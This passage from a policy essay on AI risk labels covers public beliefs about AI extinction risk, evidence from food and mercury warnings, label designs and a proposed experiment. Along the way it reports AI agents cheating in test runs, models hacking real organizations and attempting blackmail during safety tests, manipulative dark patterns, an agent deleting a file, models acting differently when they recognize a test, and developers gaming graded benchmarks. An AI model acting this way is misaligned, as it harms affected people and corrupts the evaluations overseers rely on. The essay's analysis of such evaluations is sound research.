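Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When Kestin and Soares adapted it for an audience at Harvard, they added the assumption that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded". Someone who expects governments to step in could sincerely give a high answer to their version and a low one to the original.

If a label raises someone's estimate of the risk of human extinction from 5% to 10%, nobody can show that the new estimate is less accurate. But a label that convinced people that AI will certainly destroy humanity, or certainly won't, could be criticized for making them more confident than expert opinion justifies.

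### Why ranking is easier to check than size

A researcher needs to know how much cheating the monitor misses and how closely the test resembles real work to learn a model's true rate of cheating. But the researcher can tell which of two models cheats more without knowing these things, as long as they are about the same for both models. If UK AISI's monitor caught 80% of the cheating by every model, the true rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview would be 17.6% and 9.8% instead of 14.1% and 7.8%, but GPT-5.4 would still cheat more. A survey can therefore test whether people know which model is riskier, even when nobody can score their estimates of the absolute rates.

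The ranking of models can still be wrong if the unknowns differ between them. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of one model's cheating and records a rate of 9%, but catches only half of a subtler model's cheating and records 8%. The true rates are then about 11% and 16%, so the model that looked safer cheats more. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is in a test. It adds that differences between models may partly reflect a failure to find the setup most likely to make each one misbehave.

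Small gaps in cheating rates mean little. Each model had 475 runs, so chance could easily explain the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though probably not the one between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview. Gray Swan averages over 25 scenarios, so a single scenario in which a model always cheated would add four percentage points to its rate.

It may even be possible to rank AI models by catastrophic risk. Two experts who put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and 50% could agree that a model able to break into computers unaided is more dangerous than one that can't.

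### Where AI differs from food, chemicals and cigarettes

A warning on a cigarette pack covers one product with one use, but an AI model's risks vary with the job. The same model may write software and listen to a lonely teenager. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of Gray Swan's runs. On Gray Swan's other tests, it scored 17.0% for flattery and 30.7% for "dark patterns", or tricks that manipulate users. A parent and a software company would care about different results, so a single grade would serve neither well.

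Many victims of AI failures never see the label. The team that lost its file had not given the agent any instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models hacked into real organizations during safety testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). No notice on a chatbot could have warned those organizations. Smoking harms bystanders too, but most of the harm falls on the smoker, who sees the warning on the pack. When AI failures harm strangers, a user can have an accurate belief about the risk to themselves and still be careless.

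AI products also change much faster than tobacco. Tobacco is about as deadly now as it was when the United States first required warnings, and Australian smokers who learned from a pack that smoking causes blindness could rely on that fact for life. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, so a label that accurately described the first would be badly wrong about the second. The rates also don't move in a predictable direction, since OpenAI's rates in the UK tests fell between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and then rose slightly with GPT-5.6-Sol. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name or notice, so someone who memorizes its error rate may be misinformed within months.

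Finally, scientists disagree about the size of some chemical risks, such as acrylamide's, but almost all of them agree that acrylamide in food can't end civilization. With AI, the disagreement includes how bad the worst outcome could be.

### What the public already believes

Americans were worried about AI before most of the labeling laws took effect. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That month, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a lower figure from another poll. YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned.

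None of these figures shows that people overestimate the risk, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, like the median researcher, has good reason to be very concerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll that gives a better clue. Of the 3,008 registered voters polled, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. "Likely" normally means a chance of more than half, and most of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave far lower numbers.

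Only 6% of the same voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Perhaps those 25% feel powerless or don't hold the belief very firmly. Politics may also shape the answers. Liberals and conservatives had seen the same technology improve, but according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%.

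A public this worried may learn little from a mandate. On the Bayesian account, a labeling requirement changes people's beliefs most when they are undecided and think the government would not require a label on a safe product. But 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents want to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards. A person who knows how popular such rules are would expect politicians to pass them whether or not AI is dangerous, so the mandate is weak evidence of danger. A notice that reads only "this is AI" also gives no information about what most of these people fear.

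A mandate might even reassure some of them. In the same poll, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. As Lusk and Rozan argued for GM food, a label can be good news to someone who expected a ban. But the voters who think extinction is likely but rank other issues higher may not be firm in that belief, and a mandate could still alarm them.

### What news of extreme risk does

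Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines about existential threats, five about present harms, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none.

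Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant difference. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could be due to chance. Whatever people had read, they rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

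Hoes and Gilardi concede that their "capability" question may mix up how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be, so the rise may not mean that people thought extinction was more likely. The experiments measured opinions after people had read a few headlines. Critics who worry about distraction often mean newspaper coverage, research money and legislators' time, which could shift even if public opinion did not. All three experiments took place in the first half of 2024, before the recent hacking incidents.

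Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Their beliefs about AI replacing workers changed little or not at all, and the result on humans losing control was inconclusive. The study measured these changes only from before to after reading, and did not compare them with changes among the other participants, who read neutral explanations of AI. Describing AI in human terms in those explanations made almost no difference. Moody objects that words such as "rogue" mislead readers about AI agents. This experiment suggests that the events in a story affect readers more than its vocabulary does, at least at first.

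The drop in confidence in testing could undermine labels that would rely on test results, because people who have just read about a catastrophe may trust a safety score less, even a good one.

Longer exposure can have a larger effect. At the Harvard event, Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and Kestin then raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after, the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and this group's confidence rose the most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The study is poor evidence about the general public, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk on that book and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. But it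 shows that newcomers can become more confident in their estimates of a risk that experts disagree about.

### How developers' risk reports reach the public

Developers publish much of what is known about AI failures, but few people read the original reports. VentureBeat's coverage of joint tests, in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, included Anthropic's explanation that the tests put models in difficult simulated situations "rather than ordinary use cases". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reported that the models had helped plan terror attacks and had attempted blackmail. It also included a social media post that attributed this behavior to "the AI you use every day".

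The post presented a result about staged situations as if it described daily life. Researchers design such tests to provoke rare failures, so a thorough company will tend to find more of them than a careless one. Readers who judge companies by the number of alarming findings would then rank them in the wrong order, and companies would have a reason to test less thoroughly. These news stories show only that the misreading is possible. Measuring how common it is would take an experiment in which some people read a developer's report and others read the coverage.

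### Is the public too afraid or not afraid enough?

The case that fear exceeds the evidence is mainly about catastrophic risk. The Noema essay argues that a superintelligent system would run into physical limits before it could wipe out humanity, and that researchers would have several chances to intervene. A *Nature* editorial, to which *Big bang, low bar* responds, called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. The 27% of voters who think extinction is likely also consider it much more probable than the typical researcher did in the 2023 survey.

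Those who think the public lags behind the evidence point to developers' own accounts. Axios reports that the newest models' hacking abilities surprised top researchers. Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents doing harm (33%), even though autonomous agents were behind the summer's incidents. Human misuse may well be the larger danger, but the poll suggests that the incidents had not changed most people's priorities.

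Both views could be correct, because they concern different risks. A person may overestimate the chance of extinction and not know that some AI agents cheat in most of their test runs. A warning about extinction would move that person's beliefs further from expert opinion, while a published cheating rate would bring them closer to the measurements.

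## Label designs that keep beliefs accurate, and how to test them

A published cheating rate can correct people's beliefs only if they notice it, understand it and know which product it covers, which depends on the label's design. Few researchers have tested AI labels against known risks, so most of the evidence on design comes from food labels. Some of that evidence indicates that more detail does not always help.

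### Grades or a single mark

A graded label shows the level of risk, so it doesn't give unequal risks the same warning, as Proposition 65 misleadingly does. In an encouraging example from restaurants, Jin and Leslie found in 2003 that mandatory hygiene grade cards changed diners' choices and improved their health, according to Shimshack and Ward (2010) in *Mercury Advisories and Household Health Trade-offs*.

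Graded labels on food packages have done less well. In *Food Labeling* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a box for the front of most packaged foods that would rate saturated fat, sodium and added sugars as low, medium or high and give each as a percentage of its recommended daily value. Lemmon, Grummon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of front-of-package nutrient labels designed for mandatory implementation in the USA*, compared the box with alternatives in an online randomized trial. One alternative only flagged foods that were "high in" a nutrient. According to Nutrition Insight's *Study reveals “high in” nutrition label is more effective*, the "high in" labels were better at helping people find healthier foods and did not cause the misperceptions that the box did.

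UC Davis, whose researchers led the trial of more than 13,000 adults, uses candy as an example. Candy might carry a single label, "high in added sugars", whereas the FDA's box would list all three nutrients. A shopper who saw "low" twice and "high" once might think candy is a middling food, but this is only a guess at why the box misled people.

The "high in" label is binary, like a Proposition 65 warning, but its threshold is high enough that a labeled food deserves attention. However, a food just over the threshold looks the same as one far above it. A similar label for AI agents that cheat in more than 20% of test runs would have singled out Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), but GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) would have looked the same because neither would have been labeled. A high threshold works for people who only want to avoid the worst products, but a grade is better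 for choosing among the rest.

Grades also require more knowledge from the reader. *To Ensure Success, Consumers’ Nutrition Literacy Levels Should Factor* (2026) reports a separate trial with more than 5,000 grocery shoppers, in which the FDA's box worked best for people who already understood nutrition. The FDA's proposal was still under review in June 2026, as Abern reported in *Food Labeling Reform Is Back*.

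Graders also have to choose the boundaries between levels. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, grades AI systems from "Poor" to "Excellent" by the percentage of their responses that are unsafe. The limit for "Excellent" is 0.1%, but the limit for "Very Good" is half the percentage of a reference system. If the reference system gives unsafe responses 4% of the time, a system at 2% is "Very Good". If the graders later switched to a reference system at 1%, the same system would lose that grade without having changed. Readers need the percentage as well as the grade to know how often a system gives unsafe responses.

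Companies can also improve a grade without improving the product. Research cited in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) found that public report cards on healthcare providers influenced patients' choices but also led providers to select which patients they treated. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on the graded tests. Varying the tests is a partial remedy. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gives AI models letter grades for four of the risks named in the EU's code of practice, and it runs each test in its original form, in reworded form and in more realistic tasks.

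### Rates and comparisons

Words such as "may" and "hazardous" leave readers to guess the size of a risk. A rate gives the size, provided that readers can interpret it. Research cited in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) found that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%", and absolute rates better than relative ones.

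A number without context can act as a warning. American nutrition labels list grams of trans fat without a recommended daily value, because the FDA lacked the data to set one. Few shoppers knew how many grams were a lot, so Robinson and colleagues argue that the line gave them the same warning whatever the amount. They doubt that more than an exceptional few can use numerical risk information to make sound decisions.

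In a more encouraging experiment, Erlei and colleagues asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, such as judging whether a photograph showed skin cancer or a hotel review was fake. Participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants could see each system's accuracy score from earlier testing, which identified two thirds of the bad systems. The other third had high scores, like a model that does well on a benchmark but badly on real work.

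Without scores, participants chose bad systems about as often as if they had picked at random, and with scores they chose far fewer. Scores raised their earnings by about 36 coins per ten decisions when three of the ten systems were bad and by about 24 when six were (a correct answer paid 30 coins). When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. High scores were also less reliable in that case, as only one of the four systems with high scores was good, compared with seven of eight when three systems were bad.

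Another group faced nine bad systems and one good one, and had enough information to identify the good one with certainty. These participants handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, although Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. People may not make good use of accurate product information, perhaps because they overrate their own judgment or prefer to stay in control.

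Comparing a product with the alternative is useful because people who leave a product usually switch to something else, and an absolute rate for one product gives them little help with that choice. The British message on vaping reduced false beliefs among smokers for the same reason. But the label's writer must decide which alternative to name, and people differ in what they would otherwise do.

### Naming the harm and who faces it

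More specific warnings have larger effects on trust, but it is less clear that they improve judgment. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, studied 500 Americans who read chatbot answers to health questions. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". The others first read cards that each named a risk and gave an example of a bad answer. The cards covered either general risks or health risks, and some of these participants also read how language models work.

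Average trust was 3.13 on a five-point scale with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards (d = −0.45), a much larger difference than the flattery banners produced. Cards about health lowered trust more than general cards did. Explaining how the models work had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Participants who read the cards were no more confident about when to use a chatbot (3.85, versus 3.97 with the usual line).

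All participants read the same five ChatGPT answers, which no professional had checked, so lower trust does not show that anyone judged the answers more accurately. Participants also had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate its importance, which an ordinary label cannot require.

The cards reduced people's preference for chatbots over web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. They barely changed preferences for emotional companionship, where people favored chatbots whatever they had read. A warning that works for medical questions may therefore fail for companionship, the use that worries state legislators most.

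### Mercury in fish

The strongest evidence on specific warnings comes from advice about fish. In January 2001 the FDA warned that mercury in fish can damage a developing brain. It advised pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children to avoid several large species, which it named, and to eat no more than 12 ounces of other fish a week.

At-risk households responded to the advice by buying less fish of every kind. Shimshack and Ward studied the purchases of nearly 15,000 households between 2000 and 2002, using households without children or pregnant women to estimate what would have happened without the advice. Fish consumption in at-risk households fell by about 21%. Salmon, which is low in mercury, fell by 27.9%, and white tuna, the highest in mercury of the commonly eaten fish, fell by 14.0%, though the difference between these two declines could be due to chance. The number of people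 in these households who ate almost no fish rose by nearly 60%. Only about 5% of all households had been eating more than the limit of 12 ounces per person a week, so most people who cut back were already within it.

Education made a difference to who benefited:

| At-risk households | Change in mercury intake | Change in omega-3 intake |
|---|---|---|
| All | −17.1% | −21.4% |
| With a college-educated member | −27.8% | −22.9% |
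| Without one | About 0% | −19.6% |

The less educated households lost much of the benefit of eating fish without measurably reducing the harm. An average for the whole population would not have shown this.

Other evidence partly supports these findings. In *Decline in fish consumption among pregnant women after a national mercury advisory* (2003), pregnant women in Massachusetts reported eating about 1.4 fewer servings of fish a month after the advice, although their shellfish consumption did not change. But *Which Fish Should I Eat?* describes national data in which Americans' blood mercury levels fell between 1999 and 2004 while their fish consumption did not. People may have been choosing their fish more carefully than Shimshack and Ward's purchase data suggest, since those data covered only packaged fish that people took home.

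In 2017 the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a chart that sorts 62 types of fish into "Best Choices", "Good Choices" and "Fish to Avoid", and gives the number of weekly servings for the first two. According to the FDA (2017), the "Best Choices" make up nearly 90% of the fish Americans eat. The chart also sets a minimum, because half of the pregnant women in an FDA analysis ate less than 2 ounces a week, far below the recommended 8 to 12.

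The current version, the FDA's *Advice about Eating Fish*, rates types of tuna separately. Canned light tuna is a best choice, albacore is a good choice and bigeye tuna is one to avoid. A warning about "AI" covers products at least as different as these.

It is hard to say whether the chart works. Robinson and colleagues hoped that later research would show fewer people giving up fish needlessly, but *A review of guidance on fish consumption in pregnancy* found very little research on the effects of any such advice. A European survey, *Frequency of consumption of different fish, crustacean and mollusc species*, found that people who had heard their country's updated advice were somewhat more likely to eat high-mercury species at least three times a week. That may only be because people who eat a lot of fish pay more attention to advice about it.

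### Explaining why a label is there

A label could include a line such as "required on all AI systems". If every AI system carries the label, its presence is not evidence that one system is more dangerous than another (the likelihood ratio between AI products is 1). A shopper would then have to judge each system by the contents of its label.

Saying that a label is "required on all AI systems" does not stop people from wondering why the state singled out AI. Someone choosing between a chatbot and an online forum could still take the label as a sign that the chatbot is riskier. In Bar-Gill and colleagues' experiment, a government's appeal to the public's right to know made an invented preservative seem more dangerous. I therefore expect "required on all AI systems" to do better than "you have a right to know", but both need testing on AI products.

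Labels might calm people over time, even without any explanation. In *Labeling and Informed Consent*, the risk consultant Peter Sandman argues that labels remind people of a hazard but also reduce their outrage by giving them control and making the hazard familiar. He expects the reminder to fade and the calming effect to grow. The main evidence is a fragile survey comparison in Vermont by Kolodinsky and Lusk. If Sandman is right, labels meant to keep people worried would also become less effective over time.

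### What a missing label means

People often take a missing label as a good sign, as they did with GM food and AI images, and explaining the labeling policy may not stop them.

This also matters for voluntary labels. In theory, companies should publish good results without any law, because buyers would suspect the companies that stay silent. Suppose four companies each sell an AI system, the systems fail in 1, 4, 9 and 50 of every 100 uses, and buyers assume that any system without published results fails at the average rate for such systems. If no company publishes, buyers assume 16 failures per 100 uses, so the company with the best system gains by publishing. The average for the other three is then 21, which gives the next company a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst is silent. But if buyers take silence as reassurance, the company with the worst system does best by publishing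 nothing, and the process never starts.

A more reliable design requires a label on every system, including "not independently tested" where there are no results, so the worst company can't benefit from leaving the label blank. This works less well for images and text, because a platform can't label AI content that it fails to detect. It may also hurt small developers who can't afford a test, if people read "not tested" as "dangerous".

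### Placement and repetition

People rarely use detailed information they have to look for. In an FDA study of 4,398 Americans cited by the University of Pennsylvania, only 20% consistently used the Nutrition Facts panel when buying a food for the first time, and one in eight never looked at these labels. A link to a chatbot's full safety report would probably reach even fewer people.

A prominent label uses up attention that other warnings need. Robinson and colleagues compare this to a mother giving a child a hundred warnings. If "never play in puddles" makes the child pay slightly less attention to "look both ways before you cross the street", the puddle warning may do more harm than good. The burden of an hourly or daily notice is therefore greater than the few seconds it takes to read.

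Red raises perceived risk across several cultures, according to research that Bogucka and colleagues cite, but people struggle to tell whether orange or yellow means more danger when they see both. Designers of a traffic-light grade for AI would need to check that people put its middle colors in the right order. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe a study that varied the color, position, tone and detail of labels for AI images. All of the designs convinced people that AI had made or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others.

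AI agents could sensibly show a warning when a user is about to grant a risky permission, such as permission to delete shared files. Users would see it less often than a permanent banner, and closer to the decision. This is only a reasonable guess, because experiments on AI notices have mostly tested banners and messages before or after a conversation.

### Expiry and revision

A label that lists a failure rate needs a date and a model version, because the rate may change with the next update. Agencies revised the fish advice in 2004, 2017, 2019 and 2021. That pace is reasonable for mercury but would be far too slow for AI agents.

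People may not update their beliefs when a label changes. Shimshack and Ward cite a study of contaminated milk in Hawaii, in which consumers reacted much more strongly to the bad news than to later news that the problem was solved. A company that fixes a dangerous model could therefore suffer for its old rating long after the label has changed. The opposite error is worse for users, who may keep trusting a product after an update has made it less reliable. An expiry date would solve part of this problem. When a company replaces the model, the label should change from the old rate to "not independently tested" until new results are available.

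### AI "nutrition labels"

Several groups have designed AI labels that imitate food or energy labels, and Bogucka and colleagues describe two. AI Nutrition Facts covers the type of model, the use and storage of data, and human oversight, while the Open Ethics Label covers data sources, algorithms and types of reasoning. These facts could matter to a buyer worried about privacy, but they don't include how often the system fails, and few people could work that out from the type of model.

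Bogucka and colleagues designed a one-page card that describes an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards. They gave 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public either the card or a full report, and asked them to write an email for or against using the system. People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is good evidence that a short format helps people use information, but the researchers did not compare participants' beliefs with a known risk.

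*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) tested AI labels that resemble European energy labels and the Nutri-Score food grade, and found that participants valued them as accessible. Recruiting through social media probably attracted people already interested in AI labels, and participants' familiarity with the energy and food labels may have influenced their answers. The study shows that participants liked the format, but it doesn't show whether they would read an AI grade correctly.

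Seals of approval are the simplest design and the most likely to reassure people too much. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, but raised it among people who trusted the issuer. Participants most wanted seals of verification, the kind they understood least. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports that certification labels made people more willing to adopt AI because they trusted it more. Zhou and colleagues cite another study in which certification raised trust before people had used a system and made them less vigilant. Like a Proposition 65 warning, a seal that covers both barely passing and excellent systems doesn't distinguish levels of risk, but it errs toward reassuring people rather than alarming them.

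### Weighing the gains and losses

Even a label that people understand may do more harm than good if the wrong people act on it. Robinson and colleagues express this in a formula for the total payoff of a warning, T:

T = BN·m1 + WN·m2 + BP·m3 + WP·m4

The formula divides people by whether the product is bad for them overall (N, for net negative) or good for them (P, for net positive), and by whether they stop using it after the warning:

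- BN is the gain to each person who rightly stops, and m1 is the number of such people.
- WN is the loss to each person who wrongly continues and now feels anxious or annoyed as well, and m2 is their number.
- BP is the loss to each person who wrongly stops and gives up something good for them, and m3 is their number.
- WP is the loss to each person who rightly continues but enjoys the product less, and m4 is their number.

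Only the first term is positive. Suppose that 1,000 people see a warning, and compare it with a clearer one that halves the number who wrongly stop:

| Group | Payoff each | People, first warning | Total | People, clearer warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly stop | +50 | 100 | +5,000 | 100 | +5,000 |
| Wrongly continue | −2 | 400 | −800 | 400 | −800 |
| Wrongly stop | −20 | 200 | −4,000 | 100 | −2,000 |
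| Rightly continue | −1 | 300 | −300 | 400 | −400 |
| All | | 1,000 | **−100** | 1,000 | **+1,800** |

The first warning does slight harm overall, although it helps 100 people a great deal. The clearer warning persuades nobody new to stop, but it is worth having because each person who no longer stops by mistake loses 1 instead of 20. The mercury advice failed in much the same way as the first warning, since many people who cut back gave up fish that was good for them.

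The formula omits some effects that matter for AI. It counts only effects on users, so it would leave out the harm to a team whose file an agent deleted. It also leaves out changes that companies make to avoid a warning, which Robinson and colleagues discuss separately and which may be the main benefit of Proposition 65. The payoffs are also hard to measure, and someone has to decide who is better off without the product, which is much harder for a companion chatbot than for mercury.

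### A test to run before a mandate

Before requiring a label, governments could learn most of what they need from a randomized experiment. Researchers would show each participant several AI systems with known failure rates, using no label, a binary label or a graded label. They could use simulated systems, as Erlei and colleagues did, to be certain of the true rates. They would then ask, "In 100 uses, how many times do you think this system will fail?"

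Suppose four systems fail 1, 4, 9 and 50 times in 100 uses, and the typical answers are as follows:

| System | True failures per 100 | No label | Binary label | Graded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 20 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| D | 50 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Average | 16 | 5 | 20 | 16.5 |
| Average size of error | | 13.5 | 19 | 5.5 |

With the binary label, the average belief is 20, which is fairly close to the true average of 16 and much closer than the 5 without a label. But people's answers are off by 19 on average, compared with 13.5 without a label. Someone who looked only at average beliefs would therefore recommend a label that made people's estimates less accurate. The graded label reduces the typical error to 5.5 and lets people rank all four systems correctly.

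Researchers should also report errors as ratios. Someone who answers 3 for system A is 2 points off but has overestimated the risk threefold. For a rare, severe failure, a difference of a fraction of a point could matter more than anything else in the table.

Several additions would make the test more informative:

A test can offer people a choice with money at stake, because intentions are a poor guide to behavior. In *Focus Pocus*, the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy group, reviewed transcripts of the FDA's focus groups from before the 2001 mercury advice. In 30 of 37 comments, participants said they would keep eating fish and avoid only the high-mercury kinds. Shoppers did not do this after the advice came out. If people can choose between the AI systems and a realistic alternative, such as a web search, researchers can count how many rightly and wrongly stop using the AI systems,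 and put the numbers into the formula.

To test how news of the law affects beliefs about risk, half of each group could read that the government requires the label, and the other half that the company chose to add it. The difference between the halves would measure the mandate's signaling effect separately from the effect of the label's wording, but it would underestimate the effect of a long public campaign.

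**Unlabeled systems.** Some participants should see labeled and unlabeled systems side by side, to reveal whether a missing label reassures them.

Asking people again after several weeks of use would show whether they still notice the label and whether they remember an outdated rate.

The nutrition and mercury studies both found that less educated or less knowledgeable people benefited less, so tests of AI labels need to report results by group as well as the average gain.

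The test also has to be large. Zhou and colleagues planned for about 90 people per group, enough to detect a medium-sized effect. To detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest that Ibrahim and colleagues thought mattered, a study needs about 700 per group. That is a small number compared with the millions of people who will see the label every day. Legislators should also decide in advance what results a label must achieve. For example, they might adopt a label only if it reduces the average error, preserves the ranking and does not drive people to a riskier alternative.

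### Sample wordings

The wordings below are proposals. The figures are invented, and all of them would need to go through the test above.

| Product | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Chatbot for tax questions | "Wrong on about 4 in 100 test questions. Online forums: about 12 in 100. Version 3, tested November 2026. Required on all AI systems." |
| AI agent for office work | "Broke its instructions in about 8 of 100 test tasks. Other agents: 1 to 63. Mistakes can affect other people's files." |
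| Companion chatbot | "Some teenagers have become dependent on chatbots like this. Nobody knows how many." |
| Any system without results | "Not independently tested. It may be more or less reliable than tested systems." |
| AI-made image | "Made with AI. This is not a fact-check. Unlabeled images may also be AI-made." |

The wordings for tax advice and office work are long for a small screen, so a company could show the rate and comparison first and put the rest one tap away. The comparisons require someone to have tested the alternatives in the same way, and often no one will have. In the United States, a measured rate is probably easier to defend as a plain fact than a general claim of danger, but a company could still dispute the test used to measure it.

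I am least sure of the wording for companion chatbots. It names a harm and the people who face it but gives no rate, so parents may imagine that it affects anything from a few teenagers to most of them.
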